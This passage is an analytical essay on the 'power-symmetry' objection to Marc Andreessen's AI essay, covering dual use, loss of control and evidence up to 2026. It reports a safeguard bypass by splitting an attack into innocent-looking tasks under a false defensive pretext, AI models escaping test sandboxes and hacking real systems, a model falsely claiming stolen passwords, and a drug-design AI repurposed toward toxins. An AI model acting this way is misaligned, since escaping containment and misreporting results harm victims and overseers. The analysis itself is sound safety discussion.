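# The power-symmetry objection to Marc Andreessen's "Why AI Will Save the World"

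## What Andreessen's essay promises and what it denies

The power-symmetry objection is an argument against *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), an essay by the American investor Marc Andreessen. Andreessen predicts that artificial intelligence (AI) will improve almost everything people care about, and he rejects the fear that it could kill everyone. Critics reply that an AI capable enough to bring the benefits he promises is also capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk, meaning a real chance of mass death or of people permanently losing control. They conclude that its safety needs a separate argument. "Power symmetry" is only a descriptive label for this reply, which critics word in different ways. The objection concerns two parts of the essay, Andreessen's account of what AI will be able to do and his reasons for thinking that it will not attack the people who built it.

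### The author and the debate he joined

Andreessen co-founded Netscape, which made an early web browser, and later the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). The firm published the essay on its website on 6 June 2023. Guzman (2023), in *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’*, described it the same day as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words. Andreessen was already known for such pieces, chiefly because of a 2011 essay in which he predicted that software companies would upend one industry after another.

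Andreessen also had a financial stake in the outcome. His firm backed 18 AI start-ups in 2022 and at least 10 more in 2023, according to figures that TIME took from the news site The Information. It had also invested in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The stake has grown since. In *Why Are We Here?*, his co-founder Horowitz (2026) announced more than $15 billion in new funds and put winning in AI and crypto at the start of the firm's mission. This stake doesn't make Andreessen's arguments wrong, but it is relevant because he treats his opponents' financial interests as a reason to discount their arguments.

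Two public statements that spring had brought the worst-case fears into the news. In the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March, researchers and executives called on AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. They asked whether to "risk loss of control of our civilization". By 5 May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, one of the scientists behind modern AI. A week before Andreessen's essay, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) presented a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Bengio signed this too, as did Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google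 DeepMind and Anthropic, but no leader from Meta did.

Andreessen said he wrote the essay because politicians were paying attention to AI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had urged a Senate subcommittee in May to regulate the technology, and the European Union had its AI Act in draft (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*). "The hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington," Andreessen told the technology writer Ben Thompson in Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, published later that June, and he felt he could not let it continue. In the essay he calls the mood a moral panic, like those that greeted electric lighting, cars and radio. He grants that a panic can grow from a legitimate concern, and that many new technologies have had bad results.

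### What AI will do

Andreessen writes that smarter people do better in almost every part of life, from health and income to parenting. He also credits intelligence with creating science, medicine and industry, and estimates that it has raised living standards about 10,000-fold in 4,000 years. Since AI can add to the intelligence people bring to all these tasks, he argues, it should improve the results. He told Stratechery that this would be a "forklift upgrade" that in effect makes everybody smarter, and perhaps the most beneficial advance since fire.

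Andreessen predicts from this that AI will improve most areas of human activity. Every child will have an endlessly patient and knowledgeable tutor, offering "the machine version of infinite love". Every adult will have an assistant that also serves as coach and therapist, and every scientist will have a collaborator that greatly expands the scope of their research. Chief executives, officials and teachers will have the same help. He suspects the gains may be largest for these leaders, because their better decisions affect everyone they lead. There will be many more new medicines and technologies. He expects even war to improve, because commanders with AI advisers will make better strategic and tactical decisions, and fewer people will die from their mistakes. People will get better at everything they now do with their natural intelligence, and will take on tasks that have so far been impossible,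 "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel".

Nearly all of this is augmentation, meaning that AI raises what people can do while people go on making the decisions. A general, for example, still commands but has a better adviser. In his discussion of jobs, Andreessen goes further and imagines machines replacing all existing human labour. Productivity would grow faster than it ever has, prices would fall almost to zero, and entrepreneurs would found new industries and hire people and AI to staff them. If AI took over that work too, the cycle would repeat, rising to a "material utopia". He offers this as a thought experiment and adds, "We should be so lucky." But it assumes far more capability (what an AI system can do, whatever it or its users want) than a patient tutor needs. Machines that could do every existing job would have to be able to run a laboratory, a company or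 a power station.

Andreessen makes his most sweeping remark about AI's place in the world while discussing who should control what AI may say. He believes that a small group of activists wants that control, and he warns that this fight matters much more than the earlier one over social media because AI will probably become "the control layer for everything in the world". He does not explain the phrase, but read in the ordinary way, it means that people would run most other systems through AI. That is a claim about how much would depend on AI as well as how clever it would be.

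Thompson, who largely agreed with the essay, asked Andreessen whether his hopes for AI were the kind of sweeping vision, utopian or apocalyptic, that he had just said he distrusted. Andreessen answered that he expected benefits to arrive a step at a time, and cited with approval the title of the economist Brad DeLong's book *Slouching Towards Utopia*. That answer concerns only the pace of change, since someone can expect slow progress and still expect it to reach the cures and the starships.

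### Why it will not kill everyone

The first of the five risks Andreessen examines is the one the signatories of 30 May had named. He writes that the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity is "a profound category error", meaning that it credits AI with a property that nothing of its kind can have. Animals and people, he argues, are the product of billions of years of struggle for survival, while AI is mathematics and code running on computers, "built by people, owned by people, used by people, controlled by people". In his view, AI is no more likely to come to life than a toaster, and it has no goals because it is not alive.

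Andreessen explained his reasoning to Stratechery when Thompson asked why a more intelligent machine would not do to humans what humans have done to chimpanzees. He said that evolution works through conflict and has left every living thing with a drive to fight, whereas engineers build AI as a tool, and "it has what we design into it". His argument depends on two premises: that a drive to dominate can come only from evolution or from a designer who puts it there, and that designers get the behaviour they design and nothing else. Alan Jacobs disputes the second premise in his notes on Andreessen's text.

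Thompson then asked about accidents. In a well-known thought experiment, someone gives an extremely capable AI the goal of making paperclips, and it turns the whole world into paperclips, people included. The AI need not be alive or hostile to do this. Andreessen considered the story fallacious because it requires an AI that is brilliant enough to escape every control and yet "so stupid that all it wants to do is make paperclips". People who take the story seriously reply with the orthogonality thesis, that a system's intelligence does not determine its goals. Thompson suggested that Andreessen was relying on something similar, since he expected an AI more intelligent than people and with no will of its own. Andreessen compared the thesis to the Marxist theory of false consciousness, then argued against it by pointing out that chatbots could already reason well about moral questions. That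 was a fair observation about their abilities in 2023, but it leaves open whether a system that argues well about ethics will also act on its conclusions.

Andreessen next complains that the fear is unscientific. He asks what the hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that a danger zone was near. He says the reply he mostly hears is that nobody can prove it won't happen. When Thompson asked him for a test of his own position, he pointed to the systems of the day: "Are they seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth?" Pressed on what would change his mind, he named an AI that started doing "incredibly devious things that it has decided to do", such as building its own chip plants or fusion generator, or hiring a hitman to kill him. This answer was half a joke, but it makes part of the disagreement a question of evidence. It also sets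 the point for alarm very late, when the AI would already have factories or money.

The rest of his case concerns the people who voice the fear. Andreessen uses a distinction that economists draw from the Prohibition era to divide advocates of AI regulation into "Baptists", who sincerely believe in the danger, and "Bootleggers", who would profit from rules that keep competitors out. He counts the chief executives of large AI companies among the Bootleggers, and he is suspicious of anyone who is paid to warn about AI. He suggests that AI scientists who sound the alarm may be claiming credit for the importance of their own work, and he describes the wider movement as a cult resembling earlier groups that expected the end of the world. Some of this may be true of some people, but it would still be weak evidence about what AI can do. Andreessen partly concedes this, writing that impugning motives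 is not enough and that the arguments deserve an answer on their merits.

### The risk he accepts

Andreessen dismisses three further risks. He regards the fear that AI will ruin society with hate speech and misinformation as a pretext for censorship. He calls the censors' programme "AI alignment", though AI researchers mostly use that term for getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend, within acceptable limits. He denies that AI will cause mass unemployment, arguing that cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on other things, which creates new jobs. He also denies that AI will worsen inequality, arguing that its owners will make the most money by selling it to everyone, so customers will get most of its value.

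He agrees with the fifth risk, saying there is "no question" that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do harm. He thinks banning AI would not help, because it consists of mathematics and code that anyone can learn from free courses and papers, and only a tyranny could stop its spread. He relies instead on existing laws, which already forbid hacking, bank theft and making bioweapons, and on using AI for defence. When he argues for defence, he describes AI as a dual-use technology without using the term, saying that the "same capabilities" that make it dangerous make it "powerful in the hands of good guys with good goals".

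To accept this risk while rejecting the first, Andreessen has to distinguish misuse from loss of control. Misuse is harm done by people who use AI for bad ends. A terrorist who designs a bioweapon with an AI's help is misusing it, even if the AI follows every instruction. Loss of control is harm done by an AI acting against the intentions of the people who build or run it. The killer machine of Andreessen's first risk would be the most dramatic example, and the paperclip maker a more mundane one. He drew much the same distinction in an interview with Stratechery, saying that people can use AI to do bad things but that AI itself has no drive for "conquest and domination."

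His policy proposals follow from this division. Andreessen would let large AI companies build "as fast and aggressively as they can", as long as they do not use claims of AI risk to win government protection from competitors. Start-ups should have the same freedom, without receiving subsidies or facing protected rivals. Open-source AI, which anyone may copy and modify, should face no regulatory barriers. Governments would work with companies on AI for defence, and the West would aim to beat China to global dominance in AI. He is therefore an accelerationist, meaning someone who wants developers to build AI as fast as possible under few or no restrictions. His plan contains no measure aimed at loss of control, which is consistent with his view that the danger does not exist.

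Andreessen mostly puts his claims about AI's power and his claims about its harmlessness in different parts of the essay. The table shows some of them side by side.

| Subject | On AI's power | On AI's harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| What AI is | Perhaps "the most important – and best – thing" that civilisation has produced | "a computer program like any other" |
| What it is like to deal with | "infinitely knowledgeable", with a "machine version of infinite love" | "AI doesn't want, it doesn't have goals" |
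| Its place in society | Probably "the control layer for everything in the world" | "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology" |
| How far it could go | "from curing all diseases to achieving interstellar travel" | It will not come alive "any more than your toaster will" |
| Bad actors | It will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments "to do bad things" | "a world infused with AI will be much safer" than today's |

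## The objection, premise by premise, and who has made it

The two columns of quotations do not strictly contradict each other, because a thing can be very powerful and still be safe. A hydroelectric dam can light a city for decades without drowning anyone. But engineers who call a dam safe can point to the thickness of the wall and the results of inspections, and Andreessen's critics ask what he can point to. Set out in steps, their argument runs as follows:

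1. AI will be powerful enough to transform the world.
2. Power on that scale could also do catastrophic harm.
3. Nothing in the essay shows that people will reliably prevent that harm.
4. So the essay gives nobody good reason to dismiss the risk.

### What the argument proves

Andreessen supplies step 1 himself. Besides promising cures and starships, he writes that the way AI operates will matter "perhaps more than anything else has ever mattered". His critics therefore don't need a forecast of their own. They ask what else would follow if his came true. The argument is hard for him to dismiss, because rejecting step 1 would mean giving up the cures and starships too. It won't persuade someone who thinks that today's language models are a dead end, because that person can reject step 1.

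Step 2 is only a claim about what such power could do. Andreessen comes close to granting it when he discusses the myth of Prometheus and remarks that fire can burn down entire cities. He complains that such myths ignore the far greater good that most inventions do. He may well be right about the balance, but people who agree with him about fire still want protection from it.

Andreessen would dispute step 3 most strongly. He argues that AI needs no restraint because it has no goals, and that laws and defensive AI will deal with criminals who use it. His critics reply that he asserts AI is harmless without showing it. His argument about misuse is stronger, but it depends on a forecast that defenders will stay ahead of attackers.

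Even if all three hold, the premises show only that the risk is real, not that disaster is likely. The chance of a catastrophe is the chance that AI becomes powerful enough to cause one, times the chance that someone or something then sets it on a catastrophic course, times the chance that nobody stops it. Suppose, for illustration, that AI is certain to become that powerful and that the other two chances are one in ten each. Catastrophe would then have a one in a hundred chance, which is unlikely, but few people would board an aeroplane with those odds of crashing. Andreessen's own optimism about AI implies that the first chance is close to certain, so to call the fear a category error, he needs one of the other two to be practically zero.

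Andreessen might take this as the reply he says he usually gets, that nobody can prove it won't happen. He has a point, since a demand for proof of safety could block any invention. The philosopher Amanda Askell suggested a useful test for who bears the burden of proof, which Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in June 2023 in *AI #15*, an issue of his weekly AI newsletter. She says it makes sense to leave the burden with other people only if they are trying to convince you of something, they demand evidence from you that it is false, and you are not trying to convince them that it is false. Andreessen does not meet the last condition. He opens by announcing that AI will not destroy the world and wants governments to act accordingly, so he owes some evidence, as do his opponents. Mowshowitz thinks that in key parts of alignment work researchers should treat a system as unsafe until someone proves otherwise,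 but he adds that people who hold this view still have to persuade others.

The argument doesn't settle what to do, either. Someone could admit a small risk of catastrophe and press ahead for the benefits, and Mowshowitz accepts that as a legitimate position. Andreessen could have taken it, but he would have had to drop the phrase "category error" and say roughly how small he thinks the risk is.

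### The critics

Some critics like Andreessen's forecast. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews scientists and technologists on his podcast, shares much of Andreessen's optimism about what AI will do but rejects his dismissal of the risk of losing control of it. Patel thinks AI may become more powerful than any human being, and he compares the danger to accidents that nobody intended. He needs little evidence of his own that AI could become this powerful, because an AI able to do everything Andreessen's essay describes would already have that power.

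Point Nine, another venture capital firm, replied a week after Andreessen's essay came out. *Savoring the AI Meal Without Being Eaten* agrees "100%" with his account of the benefits, looks forward to the infinitely patient tutors, and says the firm is excited to be investing in start-ups that work on such things. But it also says that a powerful AI whose goals depart from human ones could be disastrous, and that its writer would "genuinely LOVE" to hear a good counterargument. It finds in Andreessen's essay only the claim that AI has no goals because it isn't alive. That is a little unfair, since Andreessen also argues from evolution and asks for a testable hypothesis, but neither point addresses a machine that does harm while pursuing a goal somebody gave it.

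Point Nine's reply also fits poorly with Andreessen's theory of his opponents. He says the "Bootleggers" among them spread fear because they would profit from restrictions. Point Nine, like Andreessen, makes its money from AI start-ups, but it still wants the risk taken seriously.

The forum post *Why AI May Not Save the World* claims that people would find it virtually impossible to control something thousands of times smarter than they are. If so, nobody could fill the gap in the essay at step 3. The post supports its claim mostly by listing eminent people who think AI could develop goals of its own, and by observing that nobody really knows what happens inside a language model. These are reasons to doubt that people could control such an AI, which is all the numbered argument requires, but they fall well short of showing that control is impossible.

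Alan Jacobs, a professor of the humanities, focuses more on AI's character than on its power. In his notes on Andreessen's essay, he calls it "a bait-and-switch con" because it credits AI with unlimited compassion and patience when praising it, but treats it as mere code that wants nothing when somebody worries about it. Jacobs brings up the chatbot that tried to persuade a journalist to leave his wife for it. He expects Andreessen to reply that this was only a program processing text, without emotions, but by that standard Andreessen's AI tutor has no compassion either. Jacobs finds a similar switch over values, where Andreessen treats the meaning of "helpful" AI as obvious but puts "harmful" in sceptical quotation marks.

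Jacobs sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he finds it telling that Andreessen has no rational answer even to that extreme claim. His charge of inconsistency therefore does not depend on believing the claim, and Andreessen cannot dismiss it by calling him a member of an apocalypse cult.

Andreessen could answer that "patient" describes only the tutor's behaviour, meaning that it never snaps at a child, whatever goes on inside it. That reading is reasonable, and it removes the contradiction. But if behaviour is enough to make a machine patient, it is also enough to make it pursue a goal, and we can no longer tell from the fact that the machine isn't alive whether it might pursue a harmful one.

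Jacobs comes closest to the numbered argument in a note on Andreessen's list of what human intelligence has built. The list includes physics and chemistry but no weapons. Jacobs comments sarcastically that AI apparently won't augment any of the bad things people have done with their intelligence, because Andreessen has decided to pretend they don't exist. This amounts to step 2, that a tool that amplifies intelligence amplifies all its uses.

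In a short direct reply in *AI #15*, Mowshowitz calls the essay's arguments "remarkably and puzzlingly poor" given who wrote them, and passes on other people's criticisms. Sherjil Ozair had called the essay "Cargo Cult Optimism". Paul Crowley had described its case against extinction risk as Bulverism, C. S. Lewis's word for answering an argument by speculating about the motives of the people who make it. All three are complaining that Andreessen has not really argued his case. Their complaint supports step 3, but it is not the power-symmetry objection because it does not link power to danger.

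The same newsletter quotes Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch, who thought Andreessen was wrong on the merits but said that "it isn't dangerous stop worrying" was at least "a coherent position on the surface". Shear was contrasting it with the view that AI might well be an extinction risk but everyone should relax anyway. He seems right that the first position is coherent. Andreessen can believe that AI will be enormously powerful and completely safe without contradicting himself, but the more power he predicts, the stronger his case for safety has to be.

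### Why an able writer would argue this way

Mowshowitz also said he had a theory about what was going on, which he published soon afterwards. He suspects that Andreessen and like-minded people think public debate can't handle nuance, and that it in effect sets a single dial for how freely people can build things, from houses and power stations to AI. Society prospers when the dial goes up and decays when it goes down. Ideally, people would turn it up almost everywhere and make a careful exception for anything that could kill everyone. But in this view, politics can't produce that exception. Warnings about extinction just turn the dial down, and the resulting rules favour established companies and miss the real danger. Anyone who believes this has reason to cheer for progress as loudly as possible without worrying much about whether each argument is sound.

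Mowshowitz has a lot of sympathy for the idea. He thinks the dial exists to some extent, and on any practical margin he would turn it up as far as it goes, but he objects to giving up on accuracy. His example is the Covid pandemic, when most of the argument was between people who wanted more restrictions and people who wanted fewer, yet those who cared about details still got somewhat saner policies on masks and outdoor gatherings.

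The essay gives this theory some support. Andreessen writes that Bootleggers use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". If a true warning leads to bad laws as surely as a false one does, its truth hardly matters for policy. But he also defended his view of AI's nature at length to Stratechery and accepted one of the five risks outright, which would be odd if he cared only about the dial. The theory also explains a position by its holder's motives, which Crowley had criticised Andreessen for doing. Mowshowitz offers it in a friendlier spirit, to improve the conversation, but it has no bearing on whether any of the four steps is true.

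### Whether he promised only augmentation

A better defence of the essay is to dispute step 1 by arguing that Andreessen promised augmentation, not a superhuman machine. He still talks about AI this way. In *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America* (2026), a conversation with the podcaster Joe Rogan, he argued that people should think of AI less as a replacement technology than as "a universal layer of cognitive augmentation".

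This defence doesn't refute step 1, because augmentation is about who makes the decisions and step 1 is about what the AI can do. A scientist who asks an AI for a cure and gets one has stayed in charge, but the AI was still able to find the cure. To refute step 1, a defender has to say that the AI's own abilities will be fairly modest. That would make the essay consistent, but it would also shrink the benefits the essay can promise. Patient tutors and good research assistants would be very welcome, but nobody would expect them to cure all diseases or to matter more than anything else ever has.

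Several billion people with slightly better advice might transform the world between them, even if no single AI system was remarkable. Electric motors changed industry in much this way, and Andreessen himself compares AI to electricity. I think this is the best version of the reply, but it doesn't refute step 1, because AI would still have transformed the world. Modest systems scattered among billions of users are unlikely to seize control of anything, but they would give better advice to the terrorists among those users as well as to everyone else. So the reply weakens the case for loss of control but not for misuse, which is the risk Andreessen accepts.

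### How powerful, and how soon

Andreessen has since added a reply about timing in *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs*, a podcast episode that a16z posted in April 2026. He argued that both the utopians and the doomers are too optimistic about the pace of change, given the messy reality of eight billion people. He sounded more impatient in 2023, when he wrote that AI augmentation would "accelerate very quickly from here – if we let it".

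The condition at the end of that sentence lets him explain the delay. In June 2026 he told Navin Girishankar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, that the largest effects of AI were still ahead and that many of the biggest barriers were institutional. He blamed regulation, policy choices and infrastructure, according to the summary of *Beyond P(doom)* (2026). CSIS introduced the conversation by calling it a "settled question" whether AI would transform the world. So in this newer reply he disputes how fast the change will come, but not how large it will eventually be.

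AI's mathematical ability was already hard to call modest in 2025. That July, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems set at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, which was enough for a gold medal. Only a small minority of the contestants did as well. Anyone who defends Andreessen's essay by arguing that AI is weak has to account for that result.

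Medicine moves much more slowly than mathematics, where an AI can work through a proof as fast as its computers run. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring, but it still had to test the drug on patients and wait to see what happened to their lungs.

Andreessen is therefore right about the pace of many benefits, and an AI that is good at proofs may not be good at finding cures. But step 1 requires only that AI be powerful enough to transform the world, which would still be true if the transformation took thirty years. A slow pace would give people time to notice and correct faults, which might help him with step 3. However, he can hardly count on delay for safety while campaigning to remove it. In the essay he urges the West to drive AI into its economy and society "as fast and hard as we possibly can", and three years later he was still complaining about the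 barriers. The delay also doesn't apply to everyone, because a company must show that its drug is safe before selling it, while someone who wants to make a poison has no such test to pass.

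## Whether the power to help is also the power to harm

Step 2 of the numbered argument depends on dual use, meaning that the same ability can serve both helpful and harmful ends. Every large software program, for example, contains mistakes that its authors missed, and a few of them let an outsider read private files or take over the machine. To find one, someone reads the code, guesses which inputs the programmer did not expect, tries them and watches what breaks. A defender who finds the flaw writes a patch, a small change that fixes it, while an attacker uses the flaw to break in. Their work is the same until that last step, so an AI that gets better at finding flaws helps both, and a hospital's security team would ask it much the same question as a gang planning to hold the hospital to ransom.

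### Nielsen's two curves

The physicist Michael Nielsen thinks that science as a whole increases both the power to help and the power to harm. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, Nielsen (2024) argues that understanding the world more deeply lets people build more powerful tools, which let individuals and small groups do more of both. He draws the two effects as curves that rise together. The curve for harm is still fairly low. Anders Breivik murdered 77 people in Norway, but he was no threat to humanity. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill nearly everyone but lacked the weapons to do it, though Nielsen suspects that a similar group would find them far easier to develop today.

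Nielsen asks whether the curve will reach what he calls a recipe for ruin, meaning simple, cheap instructions that a small group with ordinary education and resources could follow to do catastrophic damage. Nobody knows of one now. He expects that people will eventually discover some, and that an AI much better than humans at nearly all intellectual work would make this happen sooner.

Nielsen's best evidence is past discoveries that surprised experts. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Without knowing about chain reactions, he had no reason to think that two lumps of metal could destroy a city. The same physics made nuclear power stations possible. Nielsen quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that useful and harmful techniques "lie everywhere so close together" that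 nobody can separate them.

The bomb shows that knowledge people want for good reasons can also make possible a weapon nobody suspected. But it isn't a recipe for ruin, because building it took the resources of a state. Nielsen admits that he doesn't argue in detail that such recipes exist, and he suspects that physicists and economists disagree about this because their training gave them different intuitions. So he makes a good case that the power to help and the power to harm both grow, but a weaker one that the power to harm grows enough to cause catastrophe.

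Nielsen also argues that AI could be dangerous even if Andreessen is right that it has no will of its own. A perfectly obedient AI could do enormous damage if it obeyed Aum Shinrikyo. In Nielsen's view, the amount of power the system confers matters most, whoever uses it.

### Whether the thresholds coincide

Even if both curves rise, AI may become useful long before it becomes dangerous, which is a serious objection to step 2. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that on a capability scale from 0 to 100, tutoring a child needs 40, catastrophic harm needs 70 and curing all diseases needs 90. Developers who stopped at 50 could give every child a tutor without giving anyone the means to kill millions. The objection therefore succeeds for tutors but fails for cures, because nobody could reach 90 without passing 70. If cures needed only 60, developers could stop at 65 and safely have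 both benefits.

Step 2 may therefore be true of some of Andreessen's promises and false of others. He can promise tutors without accepting Step 2, but he also promises an end to all disease. That promise may come late on the scale, because an AI would have to cure even the hardest disease, whereas someone who wants a catastrophe can choose the easiest of several routes. The easiest route could still be harder than the hardest disease, but Andreessen gives no reason to expect that.

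In February 2023, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working on safety at OpenAI, made a related point. In *Should GPT exist?*, he reasoned that if AI never becomes able to destroy the world, it will be much like every earlier technology. If it does become able to, it must first pass through a stage at which it is extremely impressive, and people could put it to good use then. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, he added that an AI that merely writes like a middling human already changes the world. He found it plausible that AI would arrive as tools no more able to plot against people than Windows 11 is.

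This supports placing tutors before catastrophe on the scale. But an early, useful stage protects people only if developers stop there, and useful products give them the money and the motive to continue. Aaronson, who also did not treat the order of events as a guarantee, gave the AI race about a 2% chance of playing a central part in human extinction and a similar or perhaps higher chance of playing a central part in saving humanity. He favoured going ahead "with extreme caution".

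He also guessed that any language model clever enough to be terrifying could surely prove deep mathematical results, such as the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. If he is right, an AI that cannot find such proofs is not yet terrifying. Finding them would not show that an AI is terrifying, though, because that ability could come well before the ability to do catastrophic harm.

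Developers could perhaps avoid the problem by building narrow systems that each help in only one field. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins can't hack a bank or run a company, however good it gets. This looks like a sensible way to get many medical benefits, and it would leave much less to fear from a machine escaping human control. But people could still use a narrow system to do harm within its field. In 2022 researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals made a small change to an AI they used to design drugs, so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of the molecules, and making them would have been a further obstacle.

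The leading companies are also building general systems. Dario Amodei, who runs one of them, Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, points out in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models could hardly program at all four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the biggest AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. Andreessen has general AI in mind too. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), a statement of beliefs published four months after his essay, he expects an "intelligence takeoff" and calls AI "a universal problem solver", but a machine that can solve any problem can also help someone commit murder.

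### When attack is cheaper than defence

Andreessen's answer to misuse, existing law plus AI for defence, does not require the thresholds to differ. In the essay, he says that he knows of no proposed misuse that is not already a crime, and that governments can ban any new one. That is a reasonable approach to fraud, where the police can learn from the first victims and protect the rest. It is much less useful against a catastrophe, because the first victims might number in the millions and prison would not deter a doomsday cult. He therefore has to rely on defence against the worst misuse.

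Andreessen gives a good example of defence when he proposes that people counter fake videos by signing real ones cryptographically. A signature is very easy to add and practically impossible to forge, so defenders have a large advantage. Whether they would have a similar advantage elsewhere depends on what each side has to do and how hard that is.

An attacker needs only one hole in a piece of software, so the defender has to close them all. Suppose a system has 100 serious flaws and the defender's AI misses each one with a probability of 1%. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least one flaw survives is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. But defenders can search their own code before they release it, and once they have written a patch they can copy it to a million machines at little cost. If both sides have equally good AI and the defenders search first, the attackers may find little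 left. Hospitals and water companies that run old software and install patches late are more exposed. A published patch also shows attackers where the hole was, so the slowest organisations become easier targets as everyone else gets safer.

Biology favours the attacker more. A virus copies itself as it spreads, but people have to make, test and deliver every dose of a vaccine. Even if AI could design both instantly, the attacker would still have difficult laboratory work to do, and the defender would still need clinical trials, factories and billions of injections.

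Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has proposed a way to improve the defenders' odds. Fortune (2023) described his 10,000-word essay, *My techno-optimism*, as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. In it, Buterin agrees with Andreessen that delaying technology does great harm, but he considers AI fundamentally different from other technologies and worth unusual care. He calls his approach "d/acc", which Buterin (2025), in *Vitalik's new article*, defines as "decentralized, democratic, and differentiated defensive acceleration". People would still advance technology, but they would give priority to the kinds that protect people.

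Better air filtering is an appealing defence because it would slow the spread of a laboratory-made virus as well as the flu, and nobody could use it to make a virus. On the invented scale, such defences raise the level at which AI becomes catastrophic, perhaps from 70 to 80, so people can safely enjoy more of its benefits. Nielsen makes the same point with missiles, where much depends on whether a country builds an effective shield before or after its rivals build the weapons. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) welcomed Buterin's stance as a synthesis of ideas that people usually set against each other. Some investors have since backed it. 80,000 Hours, which interviewed Buterin about the idea, advertised a 12-week programme for founders of defensive companies, in which the programme's backers pay the founders' living expenses in exchange for an option to invest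 $250,000.

Andreessen also wants major efforts in cyberdefence and biological defence, so he and Buterin would fund many of the same projects. They differ over the rest of AI, which Andreessen would accelerate just as hard. Buterin's approach is difficult to apply when one general model can be used for both attack and defence, since nobody can speed up only the part of it that finds flaws for defenders. People can still decide who gets such a model first, and what those recipients build before everyone else has it. But Nielsen warns that some recipes for ruin might defeat any defence, in which case the only protection would be not to discover them.

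### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

DARPA, the US defence research agency, tested how well AI can defend software in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. It planted flaws in widely used open-source programs, and seven teams entered AI systems that had to find and repair the flaws without human help. The systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. This is encouraging for Andreessen, because a defender can check a program for less than a day of skilled work costs. But the systems found more flaws than they fixed, and an attacker using similar systems would not need to fix any.

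Attackers were using AI by then too. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its Claude Code tool against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. The hackers had got round its safeguards by splitting the attack into innocent-looking tasks and telling the model that it was doing defensive tests for a legitimate security firm. The lie was plausible because the work of attack and defence looks so similar. The AI was unreliable, though, and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work.

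Models have since become more capable. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reports that during the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta escaped their test environments and in some cases hacked real systems while pursuing a task. Their developers had not intended this, but a model that can break into a company's systems during a test could also do so for a criminal who asked, unless a safeguard stopped it.

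The evidence on biology is more mixed. In April 2025 the non-profit SecureBio and its partners published the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions about practical problems in virus laboratories that are hard to answer by searching the web. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions in their own specialities, with access to the internet. OpenAI's o3 model scored 44% and beat 94% of the experts. This would be alarming if expert advice were all that a would-be attacker lacked.

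A later experiment suggests that attackers lack much more than advice. In the summer of 2025, the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models or the internet alone for laboratory tasks that resembled the steps of building a virus. Only 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet group, a difference well within chance. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks, but those differences could also have been due to chance. The tasks required handling cells and fluids, and good answers did not give participants the manual skill to do so. The trial is reassuring about novices using the models of mid-2025, but it is weaker evidence about trained biologists or the much stronger models that people had by the end of 2026.

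In November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced ones, until it could improve its misuse classifiers. These programs screen users' requests and the model's answers, and block dangerous exchanges. Johnson quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. Anthropic had therefore built models that it judged too useful to criminals to release to everyone.

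Andreessen advised readers to judge AI builders who warn of danger by what they do, not what they say. By that test, the pause lends some support to the warnings, because Anthropic gave up sales. He might reply that a company can profit from a reputation for products too powerful to release, and Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, noted that Amodei's announcement came less than two weeks after Anthropic's stock market debut. The pause is therefore weaker evidence than a measurement. It still suggests that the models were ready before the filters, and that the defence Andreessen relies on takes time to build.

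In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) agrees with Andreessen about much of this and expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against misuse. But he says that whether criminals can use a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers put in place and how they test them. The balance between attack and defence therefore depends partly on developers' choices, and developers in a hurry are more likely to make the wrong ones.

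### China and the cost of delay

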